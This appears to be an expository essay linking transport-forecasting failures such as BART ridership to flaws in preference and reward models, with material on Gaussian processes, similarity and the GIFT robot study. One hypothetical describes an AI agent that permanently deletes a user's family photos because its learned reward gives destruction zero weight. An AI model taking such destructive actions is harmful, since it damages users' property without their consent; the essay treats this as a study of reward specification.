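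Train considered BART's missing constants more important. For the forecast, Train used the constant for driving to a bus stop for people who drove to BART, and the constant for walking to a bus for the other two kinds of BART rider. After BART opened, Train could estimate the constant for walking to BART directly, and it was significantly lower than the borrowed one. If all commuters had been alike, the constant would have had to be about 2.6 lower to produce the observed share, which is equivalent to 37 extra minutes of walking. To find the cause, Train tested whether people valued riding, waiting, transferring or walking differently for BART than for buses, but found no significant difference in any of the four tests. Whatever put people off walking to BART was missing from the earlier records, so better estimates of the existing weights would not have revealed it.

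The third explanation was faulty data. Train's team had derived its 1975 transport network from a plan for 1980 that included many new bus lines. They removed the lines that did not yet exist but kept the short walks to their stops. The average walking time in the earlier sample was 1.78 times as long as in the 1975 data, though the bus system had hardly changed. Understated walking times would explain why the model still overpredicted bus use after Train removed the people who walked to BART. Train called the diagnosis tentative and planned to repeat the tests with times calculated by hand.

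### Why later rail forecasts were too high

BART's own planners expected 258,500 riders in 1975, but 131,400 came. Melvin Webber, who gave these figures in ACCESS Magazine, added that few later rail forecasts in other cities were accurate either, although McFadden's models were available to anyone. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) compiles four studies of new federally funded lines in the United States.

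| Study | Projects with forecasts | Ridership as a share of forecast, average project | Projects within 20% of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 42% | 0% |
| 2003 | 19 | 67% | 32% |
| 2007 | 18 | 72% | 33% |
| 2020 | 27 | 92% | 48% |

Some of the improvement arises because the 2020 study judged forecasts for the opening year, which are easier to make than the 20-year forecasts judged in the earlier studies. Averaging over projects also makes the forecasts look more accurate, because large projects missed by more. In total, the lines in the 2020 study carried 83% of the riders forecast. *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives a lower figure for the 2007 study, with 11% of projects within a fifth of their forecasts. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest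 American database, with 164 projects. It reports that ridership averaged 52% below forecast for forecasts made before 2000 and 22% below for later ones. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) describes an international study in which forecasts for 27 rail projects were also too high, by an average of 106%.

Model error accounts for only part of this. The Federal Transit Administration collected the reasons given for misses of more than 20% in the 2020 study. Of the 32 reasons, 14 were wrong assumptions about the setting, most often about population and jobs, but also about planned bus route changes that the local agency never made. Another 10 involved unfamiliar circumstances, such as a city's first line or a new mode of travel, and 7 involved the forecasting method or its quality control. The remaining reason was that a line was still building up its ridership.

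The project data do not show a larger shortfall for a city's first line, although one might expect it to be the hardest to forecast. In the 2020 study, the eight first lines with forecasts carried on average 108% of the predicted riders, with results ranging from 61% to 159%, while the twelve expansions into new corridors averaged 79%. These groups are small. NCHRP's *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, a review for a US highway research programme, cites a larger analysis by Schmitt of 65 transit projects, which similarly found that forecasts were no more accurate for small changes to a transit system than for large ones.

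Incentives are harder to count, since the local agencies that wanted the lines also helped to write the explanations. For *Scaling the Summit*, Voulgaris (2019) interviewed 13 people who had prepared or reviewed such forecasts. They described pressure from clients, but they also said that forecasters searched the model for mistakes when a forecast was surprisingly low and missed them when it was surprisingly high, because that looked like good news. This optimism can enter through a population estimate as easily as through the model, and a tally of causes will then list it as a bad input. In 2003 the federal agency introduced a program called Summit to calculate the time that travellers would save. Its detailed reports also exposed errors in the ridership models, and forecasts improved.

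Selection can produce overestimates even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose every proposed line would carry 10,000 riders, half the forecasts are for 13,000 and half are for 7,000, and cities build only the lines with high forecasts. Every line that opens then carries 23% fewer riders than predicted, although the forecasts were right on average. Best-of-n selection has the same effect on reward scores, because an overrated response is more likely to win. NCHRP's review mentions selection as one possible reason why actual rail demand is typically 16–44% below forecast while untolled roads carry 3–11% more traffic than forecast. Hoque's *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (2022) found traffic 6% below forecast in a later, larger sample of 1,291 road projects, still a much smaller miss than for transit.

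The review also suggests that public transport may be harder to forecast because few people use it. In a logit model, the same error in utility causes a larger percentage error in the forecast when the true share is small. If the model overstates an option's utility by 0.5, it forecasts 8% for an option with a true share of 5%, which is 60% too high, but 87% for an option with a true share of 80%, which is only 9% too high. New options usually start with small shares, so a misjudged constant distorts their forecasts most. But a small share magnifies underestimates as well as overestimates, so by itself it can't explain why most rail forecasts were too high.

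The federal agency now offers a standard forecasting program, STOPS, which it calibrated to ridership on existing lines around the country. When a city plans its first train line, data from other cities can therefore supply what local records lack. GAO reported that at least 85% of current projects used STOPS but that the agency had not yet evaluated the program's predictions. The pandemic will complicate that evaluation because many people started working from home, a change that weights fitted to earlier commutes could not account for.

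### An attribute that never varied

With BART, the analysts could at least go back and estimate the missing constant. Before an option exists, the effect of a new attribute may be impossible to estimate, and the usual training methods then choose a value that can look like a finding. Take two attributes with weights w₁ and w₂. In each recorded comparison the options differ by d₁ in the first attribute and d₂ in the second, so the utility gap is

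V(A) − V(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂

If d₂ is zero in every comparison, w₂ drops out, and the training loss L depends on w₁ alone. Most training methods add regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from fitting accidents in the data. They minimize

L(w₁) + c(w₁² + w₂²)

with c greater than zero. The only term containing w₂ is cw₂², which is smallest when w₂ = 0. The fitted model is therefore exactly indifferent to the second attribute, however strongly people feel about it. If training stops early, the weight may end up near zero instead of at zero. Without a penalty, step-by-step training leaves w₂ wherever it started, which is usually a small random number.

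Suppose an AI agent tidies a disk, and its past feedback compared fast and slow plans, none of which destroyed anything. The fitted weight on time, w₁, is −0.5 per minute, and the weight on destruction, w₂, is zero. One new plan takes four minutes and permanently deletes the family photos. Another takes five minutes and moves them to an archive. The first plan scores 0.5 higher, so an agent that picks the top score will delete the photos, even though no labeller ever approved of deleting them. w₂ is zero because of the penalty, which amounts to assuming before seeing any data that each weight is probably close to zero. The feedback narrows the range of plausible values for w₁ but not for w₂. Inverse reward design, a method for robots, takes that whole range into account instead of choosing a single value.

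The calculation is exact for a linear model. A neural reward model might change a plan's score for deletion because the plan's wording resembles something in its training data, and that change might be sensible. But the feedback would still contain no direct evidence about how much people mind losing their photos.

### Two attributes that always came together

When two attributes always change together, feedback can't separate their weights, however much the attributes vary. Suppose that in all the feedback on a chatbot's answers, every extra 100 words came with one extra useful fact. With length measured in hundreds of words, d₁ = d₂ in every comparison, so the utility gap becomes (w₁ + w₂)d₁ and the feedback determines only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 0.8, the penalty favours weights of 0.4 each, because they have the smallest sum of squares of any two numbers that add up to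 0.8.

Now the chatbot pads an answer with 500 words and no new facts. The model raises the answer's score by 5 × 0.4 = 2 and predicts that 88% of people will prefer the padded version. If people care only about facts, 50% will. If the true weights are 1.2 for a fact and −0.4 for 100 words, only 12% will. All three pairs of weights fit the feedback equally well.

The even split also depends on the units. If the analyst measured length in units of 50 words, each extra fact would come with two units of length instead of one. The penalty would then assign each fact a weight of 0.16 and each unit of length a weight of 0.32. Length would get 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 of the total 0.8, or four-fifths of the credit. The padded answer's predicted support would rise from 88% to 96%, although the feedback is the same.

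The data are enough to value an answer that adds length and facts in the old proportion, because the change in utility depends only on the sum of the weights. More generally, in a linear model with any number of attributes, the data determine the utility gap between two new options if their attribute difference is a weighted sum of differences in the recorded comparisons. Otherwise, part of the gap comes from the penalty or the starting values. In that case, collecting a few short, informative answers and a few long, uninformative ones would help, but collecting more answers of the old kind would not.

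### Unrecorded attributes and the value of novelty

When a recorded attribute varies with one that nobody recorded, the effect is similar, but the analyst can't see it in the data. Suppose each extra dollar of fare lowers a service's value by 0.4, but the more expensive services in the survey were also more comfortable, which added 0.25 per dollar. A model without comfort would estimate the fare's weight at −0.15. It would forecast well for another expensive, comfortable service but badly for an expensive, cramped one.

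Unrecorded attributes that do not coincide with anything end up in ε, and there the logit model has a bias in favour of new products. The average utility of the best available option, up to a fixed constant, is

ln [sum of exp(V(j)) over the choice set]

Adding any option, however poor, increases the sum. The gain equals −ln(1 − P), where P is the new option's predicted share. In the earlier choice between a bus with a utility of −2.8 and a car with −3.4, a red copy of the bus would get 39% of the travellers, and the average gain would be 0.50. At 0.4 per dollar, the red paint is worth about $1.25 per commuter per trip in the model. Each further colour adds to this value, which grows without limit because every option has its own ε.

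Amil Petrin measured how much this matters in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (2002), a study of what American car buyers gained from the introduction of the minivan. Models fitted only to market shares gave much larger estimates of that gain than a model that also used data on which kinds of households bought which vehicles, mainly because the extra data made the model rely less on ε. When the data show that families with children are buying the minivans, the model can attribute the purchases to a taste for space instead of to ε.

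Logit, nested logit and mixed logit all fix in advance how much unrecorded variety each additional product brings. In *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models* (2005), Daniel Ackerberg and Marc Rysman found in simulations that this assumption can bias estimates of both the benefit of new products and the response to prices. They proposed models in which an additional product can add less variety when the market is crowded. The bias concerns the value of a larger choice set. It does not directly inflate a reward model's score for a single response, since that score omits ε.

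### Reward models that score attributes separately

Some developers have returned to naming the attributes. One approach is a rubric, which lists criteria and assigns points to each. A language model checks a response against every criterion, and a program adds up the points. Another is a multi-attribute reward model, which learns from people's separate ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Both replace one overall verdict with several narrower ones, which can help separate qualities that usually occur together.

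Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach under distribution shift in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They found that existing defences against overoptimization worked poorly when prompts differed from those in the reward model's training data. Their model uses one embedding to predict both which of two responses people prefer and the ratings for each attribute. Training on the ratings made the overall score more resistant to overoptimization on unfamiliar prompts. Training on the comparisons also improved the attribute predictions, because good attribute ratings are scarce and models trained on them alone are often weak. With both kinds of data, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

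The ratings may have helped because a shared embedding has to keep the information that distinguishes a correct answer from a merely long one. But a reward model has to predict an answer's correctness from the text, whereas a transport planner can measure the walk to a station before anyone builds it. For an unfamiliar kind of answer, that prediction can be wrong too, and the model will then apply sound weights to the wrong attribute values.

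## Valuing a new option by its similarity to familiar ones

Attribute weights don't help much when nobody can list the attributes that matter or measure them in something new. People often fall back on resemblance. Someone who has never tried a particular cheese may expect to like it because it is much like two others they enjoy. Similarity-based extrapolation makes a rule of this: the new option's value is an average of the familiar options' values, with more weight on those that resemble it more. If V(i) is the known value of option i, and s(n, i) is its similarity to the new option n, then

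V(n) = [sum of s(n, i) × V(i)] / [sum of s(n, i)]

where both sums run over the familiar options. The rule doesn't require a weight for each attribute, but it does require a measure of similarity.

### One minibus, three measures of similarity

Suppose a commuter values driving their own car to work at 6, taking the bus at 2 and using a car club at 5. (A car club lets its members pick up a shared car from a nearby street and drive it alone.) The new option is the door-to-door minibus from the nested logit example. Like the commuter's car, it involves no walk, and like the bus, it carries strangers. It differs from the car-club car in both respects. Each similarity in the table starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each difference.

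| Measure of similarity | Car (6) | Bus (2) | Car club (5) | Value of minibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and walking count equally (0.5 for either difference) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.2 |
| Company counts more (0.1 for company, 0.8 for walking) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| Walking counts more (0.8 for company, 0.1 for walking) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 5.5 |

The commuter values the three familiar options the same in every row, but the minibus's estimated value is close to the bus's in one row and close to the car's in another. If the alternative were a train worth 4, the logit formula would give the minibus a 21% chance of being chosen in the second row and an 82% chance in the third.

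### Case-based decision theory

The best-known economic theory of this kind comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. They proposed that people facing an uncertain choice look back at how each available act turned out in similar situations. A person's memory is a set of cases, each made up of a problem q, the act a that the person chose, and the result r. In a new problem p, the person values act a at

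U(a) = sum of s(p, q) × u(r), over the remembered cases in which the person chose a

where u(r) is the utility of the result. This is a sum, not an average, so the number of cases matters. Suppose a diner has been to one café ten times, with a utility of 1 each time, and once to another café, with a utility of 4. If every past visit has a similarity of 0.5 to tonight, the first café scores 5 and the second scores 2. An average would favour the second café by 4 to 1. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler's later book, includes averaging as a variation on the theory.

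The sum also depends on which results have a utility of zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret zero as the aspiration level, a result that makes the person neither happy nor sad. If the diner becomes fussier and every utility drops by 2, the first café scores −5 and the second scores 1, so the ranking reverses.

An act the person has never tried has no cases, so its value is zero. The diner will therefore keep returning to a café with a positive score and try somewhere new only when every familiar café has fallen below zero. This is a plausible account of when people experiment, but it treats all untried acts alike. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a house buyer who once owned a home in one of the neighbourhoods they are considering. The original rule gives a house in that neighbourhood the same value as one in a neighbourhood the buyer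 doesn't know. Likewise, a shopper following the rule would ignore everything they knew about a producer when valuing its latest product.

They therefore let each act draw on the record of other acts:

U(a) = sum of s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r), over all remembered cases

Here b is the act the person chose in the earlier problem q. The formula compares pairs of problem and act because comparing only the problems or only the acts is not enough. For example, driving on the left in New York is more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left in London.

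### Learning similarity-based values from choices

Case-based decision theory assumes that the person knows how good each past result was. Preference data usually contain only choices, so an analyst must infer the familiar options' values and extend them to new options at the same time. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this by giving every option a hidden utility f and assuming, before seeing any data, that similar options have similar utilities. A function called a kernel specifies how strongly two options' utilities should agree. One common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

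K(x, y) = exp(−½ × [sum over attributes of κ(a) × (x(a) − y(a))²])

where x(a) and y(a) are the two options' values of attribute a, and κ(a) controls how much a difference in that attribute reduces the similarity. K is 1 for options with identical attributes and approaches 0 as they grow further apart. The factors in the minibus table come from this formula, if each attribute is 0 or 1. A factor of 0.1 corresponds to κ = 4.6 and a factor of 0.8 to κ = 0.45.

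The probability that option v beats option u is Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the noise in people's choices. This is a probit model, but its curve is much like the logit one. Training finds the hidden utilities that best fit both the recorded choices and the assumption about similarity. The predicted utility of a new option n is then

f(n) = sum of K(n, i) × β(i), over the familiar options

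Each β(i) is option i's wins minus its losses, with each result weighted more heavily the less likely the fitted utilities made it. Suppose the only feedback is that A beat B, so that β(A) = b and β(B) = −b. A new option with a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.1 to B gets a utility of 0.7b. An option that resembles A and B equally gets zero because their contributions cancel, while one that resembles neither gets zero because the feedback provides no evidence about it.

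A Gaussian process also handles exact copies better than a simple average does. If the minibus example included a second, identical bus, the value in the table's first row would fall from 4.2 to 3.6, because the bus would count twice. A Gaussian process gives options with the same attributes the same hidden utility, so listing the bus twice changes nothing unless the copy adds new observed choices.

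Later work has relaxed some of the model's assumptions. In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022) questioned whether a single hidden utility can rank everything and proposed a version that allows cyclic preferences. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people with several conflicting utilities and to options too alike for a person to tell apart. These versions still need a kernel, and the minibus example shows how much the choice of kernel matters.

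### The objection that everything resembles everything

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a 1972 essay, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), that similarity means nothing until someone says in what respect two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help. Goodman treated membership in any set of things as a property, which means that any two of n things share exactly 2^(n−2) properties. With ten things, every pair shares 256, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other. A useful comparison depends on deciding which properties are important, and that changes with the situation. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination.

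Goodman applied the argument to prediction. Suppose several measurements lie on a straight line. A new measurement on the same line would resemble them, but so would one on a curve that passes through all the earlier points and then leaves the line. The principle that the future will be like the past is therefore compatible with any forecast. Specifying the respect in which things are similar solves this problem but seems to make similarity redundant, because to say that two things are similar in being red is just to say that both are red.

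A psychological theory published five years later gave the objection a mathematical form. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A but not B) − β f(B but not A)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β determine how much shared and unshared features count. Tversky stressed that this is a family of similarity scales, not a single one. A person also selects the features to suit the task, drawing on everything they know about the objects.

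Suppose a paintbrush has a handle, has bristles and is for making art. A dish scrubber has a handle, has bristles and is for washing up. Modelling clay is soft and is for making art. If similarity depends only on shared features, and all features are equally prominent, the paintbrush is more like the scrubber, by 2 to 1. If being for making art is five times as prominent as any other feature, the paintbrush is more like the clay, by 5 to 2.

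Tversky also collected evidence that human judgements of similarity break the rules of distance. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky noted that Jamaica is like Cuba in location and Cuba was like Russia in politics, yet Jamaica and Russia were not alike at all. A kernel has to give the same similarity in both directions, so it can't reproduce the asymmetry in the first example. That matters less here than in psychology, because the kernel is used to predict what people want, and it can do that without matching their similarity judgements.

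### Can choices reveal the respect that matters?

Psychologists have defended similarity by showing that it varies systematically. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took Goodman's criticism seriously but argued that the process of comparing two things largely determines the respects in which people compare them. They cite an experiment by Barsalou in which people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context was pets than without any context. Knowledge matters too, since experts in physics group problems by the underlying principle and beginners by surface features. The relevant respect therefore depends on context and knowledge, and someone forecasting preferences still has to find out which one applies to the people and the choice in question.

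One way to find the similarities is to infer them from choices, and Gilboa and Schmeidler showed how to do this in theory. A person ranks the acts now available under many imagined histories, in which the past acts stay the same but their results change. If imagining a worse experience with an old house lowers the rank of a particular new house, the new house must be more similar to the old one than its rivals are. They proved that rankings that meet certain consistency conditions determine the similarities, apart from the unit of measurement and an amount common to all the acts. The main condition is that if a person ranks one act above another under each of two histories, the person also does so under the two histories added together. Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that this can fail. Another condition excludes some ordinary cases, such as a seller who always ranks selling 200 shares between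 selling 100 and selling 300. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) derived both the similarities and the utilities of results from preferences.

In practice, Chu and Ghahramani's method can give each attribute its own κ and choose the κs that make the recorded choices most probable, after averaging over the hidden utilities. In the minibus example, the car and the car-club car differ only in the walk, and their values differ by 1. The car-club car and the bus differ only in company, and their values differ by 3. Company evidently matters more to this commuter, so the fit should tend towards the table's second row, where the minibus is worth 2.7. This answers part of Goodman's objection, because the respect in which options are compared comes from evidence about the person instead of the analyst's intuition. Similarity still determines how far one option's value carries over to another.

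But the evidence has to include the right contrasts. If the commuter had never used a car club, the only familiar options would be the car and the bus, which differ in both company and walking. Their similarity is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 whichever counts more, so the two measures fit the choices equally well. Yet the averaging rule would value the minibus at 2.4 under one and 5.6 under the other. Attributes that always occur together cause the same problem for weights, and switching to similarities does not remove it.

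### GIFT: finding the respect in a person's purpose

A robot that learns from a few demonstrations usually can't tell which features of a choice mattered. After watching someone pack a paintbrush, for example, it can't tell from the choice alone whether the bristles, the handle or the connection with art mattered. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge to fill this gap. In the paper's example, the robot later encounters modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks most like the paintbrush, and the toothbrush has the most similar name. If the person was packing art supplies, the clay is the right match. If the person was setting aside painting supplies, none of the three objects matches, although a set of watercolours would.

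GIFT first gives the language model, GPT-4o, pairs of movements made in the same scene. One is a movement the person prefers, and the other comes from a simple controller, such as a planner that takes the shortest path. The model receives both as lists of measurements, such as the distance between two objects at each moment, with a description of each measurement. It then has to state a purpose that would explain the difference. If the person's route keeps a cup of coffee away from a laptop and the shortest path doesn't, a useful answer is that the person keeps liquids away from electronics. "Avoid laptops" would also fit, but the robot would then needlessly steer a stapler around a laptop and still carry water over a phone.

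A second request asks the language model what the objects in the demonstrations have in common, given this purpose. A third asks it to match each new object to a familiar object that plays the same role, or to label it a "distractor". The program then scores a movement with the clay as if the clay were a paintbrush in the same position. The reward model, a logit model over whole movements, does not change after training. In terms of the averaging rule, the matched object has a similarity of 1 and every other familiar object has 0.

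Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated robot arm and more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They compared it with three other ways of matching objects:

- by image, using embeddings from the vision model DINO, averaged over three generated pictures of each object
- by text, using embeddings of the objects' descriptions from the language model BERT
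- by asking GPT-4o to match the objects without telling it the purpose.

The score was the share of pairs in which a method picked the movement the person would prefer, counting a tie as half. The table shows how much GIFT improved on the best of the other three methods.

| Task | What the person wants | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Place a mug | Keep liquids away from objects that water would damage | 7% |
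| Sweep a spill | Sweep paper items away from the spill | 7% |
| Pack a backpack | Pack art supplies, or pack reading material | 20% |
| Store items in a drawer | Store valuables, or store electronics | 20% |

The gains were largest in the two tasks where the same objects could serve different purposes, as one would expect if the purpose is what helps. BERT dates from 2018 and DINO from 2021, so newer embeddings might have narrowed the gap with the first two methods. The third comparison is more informative because it uses the same language model as GIFT. Without the purpose, GPT-4o often failed to recognise relevant objects. But this version skipped both requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The "person" in the simulations was a reward function the researchers had specified, so the tests show that GIFT can recover a purpose that exists and is fairly simple to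 state.

### Why a better threshold did not help

An embedding measures how similar two objects are, so the image and text methods need a threshold above which two objects count as a match. A badly chosen threshold could make a good measure look poor, so Amin and colleagues also tested these methods with the threshold that worked best on the test objects, which they could find only by looking at the correct answers. Even then, a threshold that avoided one kind of mistake led to another.

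No similarity threshold could admit modelling clay while excluding toothbrushes and broomsticks, because these were more similar to the paintbrush than the clay was, both in appearance and in name. Amin and colleagues write that the same thing happened with valuables, where a paper ring was closer to a diamond ring than a laptop was. But the caption to their plot of those similarities describes the opposite pattern, so the art supplies are the safer example.

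Two of the tasks were repeated on a real robot arm, with GPT-4o inferring the purposes from the arm's recorded movements. GIFT gave the highest probability to packing the clay and to storing an iPhone, while misleading resemblances caused errors in the other methods. This shows that the inference can work with physical demonstrations, but the test involved only a few objects.

### What the error bound assumes

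Scoring clay as a paintbrush could go badly wrong if the two deserve different scores. Amin and colleagues offer a bound on this error. They assume that reward changes smoothly with similarity, so that for any two situations x and y,

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ L × (1 − K(x, y))

where R is the learned reward, K is the similarity given the purpose, and L is a constant. Replacing each situation in a movement with its familiar counterpart then changes the total reward by at most L times the sum of (1 − K) over all the steps. With L = 10 and 20 steps, the error is at most 10 if every match has a similarity of 0.95, and at most 2 if every match has a similarity of 0.99.

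The bound offers little reassurance about GIFT as Amin and colleagues built it. The language model answered only yes or no, so K is 1 for every match and the bound is zero. The bound would still be zero if the model mistook the toothbrush for an art supply, because the smoothness assumption would then require a toothbrush and a paintbrush to earn the same reward. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel is binary and suggest that a graded measure could satisfy the assumption. Even with a graded measure, the bound compares GIFT's score with the score the learned reward would have given the new movement directly. They developed GIFT because that direct score is unreliable for unfamiliar objects, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee doing what the person wants.

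The main limitation Amin and colleagues report is that the language model may describe the purpose too broadly or too narrowly. A person who packs a paintbrush and a tube of paint could want painting supplies, art supplies or everything for a day at school. All three purposes fit the demonstrations, but the clay belongs only with the last two, and a calculator only with the last. This is Goodman's problem of many curves through the same points, and GIFT relies on the language model's estimate of what people usually mean to choose among the purposes. GIFT also can't express uncertainty about its choice. The robot treats any object labeled a "distractor" as irrelevant, so it leaves the clay behind with the same confidence whether the person dislikes clay or the language model has misread the purpose. Amin and colleagues propose that a later version measure its uncertainty and ask the user questions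 to refine the purpose.

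## Choosing between attributes and similarity

Adding up attribute weights and averaging over similar options give identical answers if the measure of similarity is suitable. *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, 2008) made this point about how people learn numerical relationships, and *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) set out the mathematics. Switching from weights to similarities may therefore leave every prediction unchanged. The choice of similarity measure does affect predictions, most of all for options far from anything in the data.

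### A weighted sum is also a similarity score

Chu and Ghahramani's method predicts a new option's utility, f(n), by adding up K(n, i) × β(i) over the familiar options, where β(i) reflects option i's wins and losses. Their Gaussian kernel K measures closeness. A linear kernel instead multiplies the two options' values of each attribute and adds up the products:

K(n, i) = x₁(n)x₁(i) + x₂(n)x₂(i) + ...

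Collecting the terms for each of the new option's attributes turns the formula into

f(n) = w₁x₁(n) + w₂x₂(n) + ..., where w₁ = sum of β(i)x₁(i) over the familiar options, and so on

Attribute-based extrapolation gives an attribute a large positive weight if the winning options had more of it than the losing ones. The attribute model exactly matches a similarity model when the analyst fits it with the usual penalty on squared weights. Lucas and colleagues show that, conversely, any kernel (a measure of similarity) corresponds to a linear attribute model, though possibly one with infinitely many attributes.

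A reward model's last layer is a weighted sum over an embedding. If developers keep the embedding fixed and train only that layer, the score of a new response can also be written as a sum of past judgments, each weighted by how similar the new response is to the one judged.

Mixed logit uses the same kernel for a different purpose. Suppose commuters differ in how they feel about travelling with strangers, and the weight on that attribute has a standard deviation of 2 across the population. Two buses both have the attribute, so their utilities have a covariance of 2² = 4, while the covariance between a bus and a car is zero. Each option's own ε adds a variance of about 1.6, which gives the two buses a correlation of 4/5.6, or 0.71. In general, the covariance between two options is a linear kernel that multiplies their values on each attribute, scales each product by the variance of that attribute's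 weight, and adds the results. Options with the same attributes are therefore close substitutes in the model, even though nobody rated their similarity.

### A response four times as long as any in the feedback

Suppose labellers have judged chatbot answers of 100 to 500 words, and an answer's value equals its length in hundreds of words. An answer of length 1 is then worth 1, and an answer of length 5 is worth 5. These two answers are enough to work out what each kernel predicts for an answer of length 20.

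The linear kernel with a constant term is K(x, y) = 1 + xy. The similarity of the short answer to itself is 2, that of the long answer to itself is 26, and that between the two is 6. The only βs that reproduce both values are −0.25 for the short answer and 0.25 for the long one. The new answer has a similarity of 21 to the short answer and 101 to the long one, so

f(20) = 0.25 × 101 − 0.25 × 21 = 20

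In this unusual sense of "similarity", the 2,000-word answer is more similar to the 500-word answer than the 500-word answer is to itself. This is why the prediction can be so much higher than every known value.

A local kernel measures closeness. With K(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/8), two answers whose lengths differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.88, and two that differ by 5 have a similarity of 0.04. At a difference of 15 the similarity is practically zero, so the known answers contribute almost nothing and the prediction returns to the prior mean, the value assumed before seeing any data. Schulz (2019) notes in *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”* that modellers normally set this mean to zero. The table compares the two kernels with one possible truth, in which readers tire after 600 words and each further hundred words lowers an answer's value by 0.25.

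| Length (hundreds of words) | Linear kernel | Local kernel | Possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The kernels nearly agree at length 3, between the two judged answers. At length 20, the linear prediction is 17.5 too high and the local one is 2.5 too low. The feedback contains no evidence for or against the last column. Adding a squared term for length would not reveal the peak, because the values at all five recorded lengths lie on a straight line and the term would get a weight of about zero.

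When a program searches for the highest score, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Among answers of up to 2,000 words, a search using the linear kernel would choose the longest, which has a predicted value of 20 but an actual value of 2.5. Length bias in reward models is a practical case of this error. A search using the local kernel would choose an answer of about 500 words, with predicted and actual values of 5. It would miss the best answer, which has a value of 6, but the only harm from underrating an option is the missed gain, because the search never picks it. The missed gain can still be large, and would be 15 here if readers did want ever longer answers.

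How strongly the local kernel discourages unfamiliar answers also depends on where zero lies. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores, so a model fitted to them might score the five known lengths from −2 to 2. A wholly unfamiliar answer would then score zero, the same as a 300-word answer and higher than the 100-word and 200-word answers that people have judged. If every familiar answer to a hard prompt scored below zero, the search would choose the unfamiliar one. The diner in case-based decision theory likewise tries an unfamiliar café when every known one has become a disappointment. A developer who wants the search to stay near judged responses has to set the prior mean below the score of an acceptable answer.

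### People mostly extrapolate in straight lines

Labellers and forecasters also have to guess beyond their experience, and psychologists have studied how people do this with simple quantities. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked 108 students to learn how the amount of an unnamed substance affected arousal. On each of 200 training trials, a student saw an amount as the length of a bar, predicted the arousal level and then saw the correct answer. The scale for the substance ran from 0 to 100, but the training amounts all lay between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 30 of them for amounts outside the training range.

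Some students had learned a straight line, some a curve that levelled off, and some a curve that rose to a peak at 50 and then fell. Inside the training range, their predictions for new amounts were off by an average of only 3.2 points on a 250-point scale. Outside it, nearly all the students predicted arousal levels well beyond those they had seen, in roughly the right direction. On average, their predictions were too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

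The peaked curve is the closest parallel to the length example. Of the 36 students who learned it, 29 extrapolated at both ends and five only at the low end. The other two repeated responses from training, as they would if they relied on the most similar remembered case. At the top of the scale the curve falls almost to zero, but the 29 students predicted 81 on average, even though they had seen the curve bend. A straight line continuing the curve's slope at 70 would give about 80.

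DeLosh and colleagues compared four models with these results. Two that learned a formula did not reproduce the pattern of errors, and one that relied on similarity alone gave answers that barely went beyond the range of the learned responses. A hybrid called EXAM fit best. It finds the most similar remembered case, then adjusts its answer along the slope between that case and its neighbours. EXAM also did well in later tests in McDaniel and Busemeyer's *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (2005), according to Lucas and colleagues, but it can't explain how some people extrapolate curves.

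Other experiments suggest that people start with a strong expectation of a rising line. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned from the previous participant's answers. Whether the first participant learned from a falling line, a U-shape or random points, later participants tended to produce a line that rose one for one. Lucas and colleagues' model includes this expectation as a prior that makes a rising line 800 times as likely as an arbitrary smooth curve. The model then weights linear, quadratic and local kernels by how well they fit the data, so the analyst need not choose one in advance. For the answers of length 1 to 5, it would favour the rising line.

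What people already believe about a subject also affects how they extrapolate. A doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, reports that people fell back on these beliefs even after learning a different relationship very well. The experiments tested numerical relationships, not preferences. They show what people tend to assume, and a labeller asked to imagine a 2,000-word answer might well overrate it for the same reason the linear model does.

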